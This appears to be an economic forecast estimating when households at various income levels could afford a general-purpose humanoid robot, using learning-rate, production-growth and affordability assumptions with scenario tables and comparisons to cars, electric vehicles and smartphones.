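The banks' errors for 2025 and 2026 were not all overestimates, which is some evidence against deliberate exaggeration in the short run. Banks have more incentive to exaggerate forecasts for 2050 or 2060, because a large number attracts attention now and nobody can check it for decades.

Sales in 2027 will provide a much earlier test. Goldman expects 76,000 humanoid robots to be sold that year, while Bank of America expects 290,000. If shipments stayed at their pace from the third quarter of 2026, they would reach about 64,000.

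## When could low-income households own a general-purpose robot?

On central assumptions, one in ten of the poorest fifth of American households would own a general-purpose robot in about 2053. The date would be 2038 on favourable assumptions and after 2060 on unfavourable ones. The typical household in a lower-middle-income country would own one before 2060 only on favourable assumptions, and a household at the extreme poverty line would own one only if somebody else paid for it.

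The estimate has four steps: what each household could pay, how many times production must double for the price to fall to that level, how many years those doublings would take, and how long it would take before robots can work unaided and reach poorer countries.

### What each household could pay

Refrigerators and washing machines spread widely when they cost around two months' income. A household has no reason to pay more than the robot's work is worth to it, so the target price is two months' income or the value of that work, whichever is lower. Subtracting sales tax, import duty and $100 for shipping gives the maker's price. To earn a 35% gross margin, the maker has to build the robot for no more than 65% of that price.

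| Reference household | Two months' income | Value of the robot's work | Maker's price | Unit cost needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth, rich country | $3,300 | $20,600 | $2,960 | $1,900 |
| Typical, lower-middle-income country | $480 | $1,340 | $270 | $175 |
| Extreme poverty line | $210 | $410 | $60 | $40 |

Two months' income is the lower figure for all three households. Shipping and tax make up 10% of what the American household pays and 71% of what the poorest household pays.

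Incomes will rise over the decades this takes, so the estimate assumes growth of 1% a year after inflation for the American household and 4% for the middle household. By 2050 the middle household would have about $7,400 a year, and a unit cost of $555 would be low enough. The estimate assumes no growth for the household at the poverty line, because a family whose income rises is no longer at the line, though many families will leave it. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) estimates that 1.5 billion people escaped extreme poverty between 1990 and 2022 and that 838 million were still extremely poor in 2022. It projects that 9% of the world's population will be extremely poor in 2030.

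The middle household, on $7 a day per person, matters most for the world total. About 3.8 billion people lived on less than $8.30 a day in 2022.

### How many doublings

Makers will have produced roughly 75,000 humanoids by the end of 2026. IDC counted about 18,000 for 2025, a rise of 508% according to CGTN (2026), which implies about 3,000 in 2024. Another 54,000 or so in 2026 would bring the total to 75,000. Using the much higher counts from Chinese industry bodies would hardly change the result, because if past and future output are both 50% larger, the number of doublings between them stays the same.

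The next table shows how far production has to grow to bring the unit cost down to $1,000.

| Unit cost today | 20% learning rate | 15% learning rate | 7% learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | 10 doublings, 70 million robots | 14 doublings, 900 million | 30 doublings, 100 trillion |
| $20,000 | 13 doublings, 830 million | 18 doublings, 26 billion | 41 doublings |
| $30,000 | 15 doublings, 2.9 billion | 21 doublings, 150 billion | 47 doublings |

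Nobody will make 26 billion robots, let alone 100 trillion, so only four of the nine combinations are physically plausible.

Unitree's humanoids cost a little under $9,000 each to make on average, but most of its robots have no working hands. Adding a pair would bring the cost of parts for its small G1 to about $18,500, and UBTECH's adult-sized robots cost about $30,000 each to make. The central case therefore starts at a cost of $20,000 per robot. It assumes a learning rate of 15%, close to the 13% in UBTECH's results and in Unitree's when its four-legged robots are included in its production experience.

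A count of all humanoids may understate how much learning is still to come, because few of them are the right size. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size, according to CGTN. If a quarter of the 75,000 are full-size and only those count toward learning, production has two more doublings to come, and the American household could own a robot in about 2046 instead of 2053.

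### From doublings to years

The three production paths below start from 60,000 robots in 2026. On the slow path, output grows by 30% a year until 2040. On the central path, it grows by 50% a year until 2040, and on the fast path it doubles every year until 2035. Growth then drops to 10% a year on each path.

| Path | Made in 2030 | Total by 2040 | Total by 2050 | Total by 2060 | Doublings by 2040, 2050 and 2060 |
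|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 170,000 | 10 million | 51 million | 160 million | 7.1, 9.4, 11.1 |
| Central | 300,000 | 52 million | 360 million | 1.2 billion | 9.4, 12.2, 13.9 |
| Fast | 960,000 | 270 million | 1.1 billion | 3.4 billion | 11.8, 13.9, 15.5 |

Most of the doublings come early. The central path has more than nine by 2040 and fewer than two in the 2050s, so a robot that is far too expensive in 2050 will probably still be too expensive in 2060.

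Electric car sales grew almost exactly as fast as the central path assumes for robots. The world bought about 130,000 electric cars in 2012, according to *Electric cars fend off supply challenges to more than double global sales* (2022), a commentary by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Sales passed 20 million in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). That is growth of 47% a year for 13 years. The central path goes from 135,000 robots in 2028 to 19 million in 2041, also over 13 years. The IEA notes that electric car sales rose by about 3.5 million in each of the last five years, so percentage growth slowed well before the end of the period. Cars also had a proven use from the start.

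The growth in American car numbers supports the slow path. FHWA's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900-1995* (1997), a table from the US highway agency, lists 77,400 cars in 1905, almost the same as the number of humanoids at the end of 2026. There were 6.7 million cars after 14 years and 23.1 million after 24, compared with 10 million and 51 million humanoids on the slow path. The car figures cover one country and leave out scrapped vehicles, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Numbers can also fall, as car registrations did by a tenth between 1930 and 1933.

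The fast path, doubling every year for nine years, has no precedent among these products. Smartphone sales grew fastest in 2010, by 73%, according to the market-research firm Gartner (2016). By 2015 they had reached 1.4 billion, but growth had slowed to 14.4%. The comparison is imperfect because smartphones were already selling in the hundreds of millions by 2010, while humanoids start from almost nothing.

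Forecasters have underestimated humanoid production so far, which is a reason not to dismiss the fast path. In 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* forecast 38,000 shipments in 2030. Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000 in 2026 alone. Morgan Stanley began 2026 expecting 14,000 shipments in China that year, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and again to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). In April 2026, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* forecast more than 510,000 shipments in 2030. By September, IDC had raised that forecast to more than 750,000, according to TechNode. Both IDC figures lie between the central and fast paths.

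### Unaided work and the wait in poorer countries

The best robot software failed 87.6% of simulated household chores in 2025 and 54.6% in 2026. If the failure rate keeps falling by the same proportion, 38% a year, it will drop below 1% in about 2035. A robot that attempts ten chores a day would then fail about once every ten days. At half that pace, the rate would reach 1% in 2043. To reach 1% by 2030, it would have to fall 63% every year. Two results are weak evidence of a trend, and real homes are harder than simulated ones. However, 2035 also fits Morgan Stanley's view that a capable household robot is about a decade away.

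Makers can work on robots' abilities and costs at the same time, so the wait depends on whichever takes longer, not on the sum of the two. In the central case, costs take longer, and the price falls to what the American household can afford 18 years after robots can work unaided. The two are still connected, because few people would buy the 2.3 million robots in the central path for 2035 if they weren't useful by then.

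Poorer countries then have to wait for dealers, spare parts and repairers. Fink and colleagues estimate that the quickest tenth of countries adopted cellphones within 11 years of their invention and the slowest tenth took 19 years or more, a gap of eight years. For cars the gap was 54 years. In their data, Africa is 10 to 50 years or more behind the world average for most technologies. Part of these gaps comes from low incomes, which the target prices already account for, so the estimate here adds only four years in the favourable case, eight in the central case and 20 in the unfavourable one.

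Early sales suggest that this wait will happen. China exported about 30% of its humanoid robots in 2025, according to figures from the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance published by CNMRA. North America took 30% of those exports, Europe 25%, the Middle East 20%, East Asia 18% and Southeast Asia 7%, leaving no measurable share for India or Africa. Africa's share of electric car sales is also small. Africans bought nearly 25,000 electric cars in 2025, up from about 4,000 in 2023, according to Down To Earth's *Electric vehicle sales projected to reach 23 million globally in 2026*. That was only about one in 800 of the electric cars sold worldwide, and three countries accounted for nearly 70% of the African sales.

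### The dates

Each date below is when 10% of households with about that income would own a robot.

| | Favourable | Central | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost today | $9,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Learning rate | 20% | 15% | 7% |
| Production path | Fast | Central | Slow |
| Robots work unaided | 2030 | 2035 | 2043 |
| Extra wait in poorer countries | 4 years | 8 years | 20 years |
| **Poorest fifth, rich country** | **2038** | **2053** | **Not by 2060** |
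| **Typical, lower-middle-income country** | **2051** | **Not by 2060** | **Not by 2060** |
| **Extreme poverty line** | **Not by 2060** | **Not by 2060** | **Not by 2060** |

In the central case, a robot costs about $2,510 to make in 2053, when the American household could afford one that costs up to $2,560 to make.

In the favourable case, the price is low enough by 2032, but there aren't yet enough robots. Morgan Stanley projects that when 10% of all US households own a humanoid, only 3% of those earning $50,000 to $75,000 will. At that ratio, about 30% of all households would own one by the time 10% of the poorest fifth did. If rich countries have 500 million households, that means 150 million robots in use. If robots last five years, the fast path reaches that number in 2038 and the central path in 2048. Those dates assume that almost every robot goes to a home in a rich country. If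 half went to workplaces or elsewhere, the dates would slip to 2044 and 2055.

In the central case, the middle household still can't afford a robot in 2060, when one costs about $2,090 to make and the household could afford one that cost $850. In the favourable case, the robot becomes affordable in 2047, but the household waits until 2051 to get one. If its income grew by 2% a year instead of 4%, the date would be 2058.

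Even in the favourable case, a robot in 2060 would cost a household at the poverty line about $700 including shipping and tax, which is nearly seven months of its income.

### Which input matters most

The next table shows when the American household could afford a robot as we change one input at a time. It does not account for whether enough robots would be available.

| Input | Central value | Better value | Price in reach | Worse value | Price in reach |
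|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 15% | 20% | 2041 | 7% | After 2060 |
| Unit cost today | $20,000 | $9,000 | 2039 | $30,000 | After 2060 |
| What the household pays | 2 months' income | 3 months | 2044 | 1 month | After 2060 |
| Production path | Central | Fast | 2046 | Slow | After 2060 |
| Gross margin | 35% | 20% | 2048 | 50% | 2060 |

The learning rate has the largest effect. In 2060 the robot costs $900 to make at a 20% learning rate and $7,300 at 7%, about eight times as much. Assuming a unit cost today of $30,000 instead of $9,000 multiplies the 2060 cost by 3.3, and switching from the fast path to the slow one only doubles it. Unitree's humanoid accounts alone give a learning rate of 7%, so the optimistic half of this forecast depends on that figure understating the true rate.

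The affordability rule is the weakest assumption for the American household. The limit of two months' income is based on refrigerator purchases, but many poor American families own cars that cost more than that, because a car gets them to work. If a robot were as useful as a car and lenders treated it like one, the household might pay the full $20,600 that the robot's work is worth. The price would then be low enough by 2030, and when the household could own one would depend on software and on the number of robots made.

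But if $500 of a robot's cost is raw material that never gets cheaper, the American date is delayed from 2053 to 2058. That $500 is almost three times the unit cost the middle household could afford today.

### Routes to an earlier date

Replacing the legs with wheels cuts the parts bill for a robot like Tesla's Optimus by about a third. If the same saving applied to the whole unit cost, that cost would fall to $13,300 today, and low-income households could afford the American price in 2044, nine years earlier than with legs. On the central path, manufacturers wouldn't have made enough robots until 2048, though cheaper robots would presumably sell faster.

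A much lighter wheeled robot could save far more. Nori's A3 sells for $1,688, so its unit cost is about $1,100 if the margin is 35%. That is below the $1,900 unit cost that the American household needs. But the A3 can lift only 1.5 kg per arm, and its owner has to train it. If better software enabled such a cheap robot to do useful housework, and its unit cost halved to $550, the middle household could afford one in 2050, and ownership among such households would reach 10% in about 2058. That would be earlier than in the central case, without any unusual growth in production.

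Companies in China already rent out humanoids, and AgiBot's X2 is popular for hired entertainment, according to Counterpoint Research. On the central path, a new robot would sell for about $10,700 in 2035. If a rental firm used it 3,000 hours a year and wore it out in three years, the purchase price would come to $1.19 an hour. Repairs at 7.5% of the price a year and interest at 4% would add about $0.41, bringing the total to $1.60. A four-hour visit would therefore cost the firm $6.40 and save the American household two hours, worth $18. The remaining $11.60 would have to cover a van, a driver and the firm's profit, so transporting the robot could cost more than the $6.40 for its use. Rental wouldn't work for the middle household, because even after a decade of wage growth the same visit would save it only about $2, less than the robot alone would cost.

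**Sharing.** Three American households that each put in two months' income could buy a robot together in 2036, 17 years before one household could buy it alone. Their shares would still be worth paying even if the robot wore out three times as fast. Moving the robot between homes would be easy in a block of flats with a lift. Three middle households could afford one together in 2057, but the eight-year wait for dealers and repairers would delay the purchase until 2065.

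Sharing does less for the very poor. Ten households at the poverty line could pool about $2,100. A robot working 12 hours a day at half a person's speed would save the group six hours of work a day, worth $657 a year at $0.30 an hour. After electricity, batteries and faster wear, the robot would be worth only about $450 to the whole group, so the limit would be the low value of its work rather than a shortage of cash.

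If a three-year-old robot sold for 40% of its original price and worked for two more years, the American household could afford one in 2040. By 2042, about 20 million robots would be that old, and half of them would be enough for a tenth of the poorest fifth of homes in rich countries. A used market could bring the date forward by about a decade, provided that gears and hands last long enough for people to want a used robot.

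**Public purchase for care.** A robot that replaced an hour a day of paid care would be worth about $34,500 to an American public programme. After tax, shipping and a 35% margin, that leaves $20,700 for the unit cost, slightly more than such a robot costs to make today, so price is not an obstacle. The programme still has to wait until a robot can safely stay alone with a frail person, which will probably take longer than teaching one to wash dishes. If robots could do this by 2040, poor families with a disabled member could have them more than ten years before their neighbours.

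**Cheaper production through robots and AI.** Labour and factory overheads made up only 18% of Unitree's production costs in 2025. If robots did all of that work at no cost, low-income American households could own a general-purpose robot in 2048 instead of 2053. The saving would be much larger if automation also reached the suppliers who cut gears, wind motors and refine metals. Halving the unit cost, on top of ordinary learning, would bring the date forward to 2040. AI could also raise the learning rate by helping engineers design cheaper joints, and speed up production by making robots more useful. With a 20% learning rate on the fast path, the $20,000 robot would become affordable in 2036, and there would be enough robots in 2038.

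Progress in AI is the only factor that would improve cost, usefulness and production at once, so it is the most likely reason the central date would be too late. It helps poorer households less than it seems to, because it doesn't change shipping costs, import duties or low local wages. Even with a 20% learning rate and the fast path, the middle household couldn't afford the $20,000 robot until 2057.

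### What could delay it

**Trade barriers.** Chinese makers shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). A robot built without Chinese parts costs perhaps $45,000 instead of $20,000. On the central path, it would still cost about $4,700 to make in 2060, well above the $2,750 that the American household could then afford. Tariffs or bans alone could therefore delay ownership for the poorest Americans from the early 2050s to beyond 2060.

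Buyers elsewhere would lose much less. China exports 30% of its humanoids, and North America takes 30% of those, or 9% of the total. Losing that output would delay learning by about a seventh of a doubling in production. A deeper split would raise costs for everyone. Smart Analytics Global's *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030* warns that the market may divide into "two increasingly separate ecosystems". If manufacturers in each learned from only half of the world's production, costs would be 18% higher and the American date would slip to 2057.

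**Magnet shortages.** If a shortage froze output at its current level for two years and growth then resumed as before, low-income American households could own a robot only a year or two later than forecast, since their incomes would keep rising. A permanent shortage would cause a longer delay. In the central path, manufacturers build 45 million robots in 2050, which would require about 160,000 tonnes of magnets at 3.5 kg per robot. To meet that demand, mines and magnet factories would have to expand along with robot factories. Otherwise, robot makers would have to switch to heavier motors.

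Power cuts would reduce the work a robot does, though it would cope better than a refrigerator because it has a battery and can wait to charge. If power cuts halved its working hours, its value to the middle household would fall from $1,340 to about $670, which is still more than two months' income. At a quarter of the hours, it would be worth about $330, and the value of its work, rather than the household's cash, would limit what the household would pay.

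Public money could help, but robots would have to compete for it with basic appliances. CLASP, an organisation that promotes efficient appliances, argues in *The Missing Piece of Energy Access* (2025) that about $7.5 billion a year of spending on energy access should go towards appliances. Families who have just got electricity would gain more from lights, fans and refrigerators, which cost less than robots and already work.

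Cheap single-task machines, such as washing machines, leave less housework for a robot to do. If they did half of the housework that the robot would have done, the robot's value to the middle household would again fall to about $670. The household would also have spent money on these machines that it could have saved for a robot.

Many families don't buy even these machines. Rao and Ummel (2017), in *White goods for white people?*, found that around 2011 only 17.3% of urban Indian homes had a washing machine, while 46.9% had a refrigerator. In urban Brazil, 49.3% had a washing machine and 94.9% a refrigerator. Indians weren't buying the small, cheap refrigerators that were common in South Africa, and when Indian refrigerator prices fell, ownership rose more among richer families than among poorer ones. Many families might also choose not to buy a robot they could afford, in which case 10%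 ownership would come later than any of these dates.
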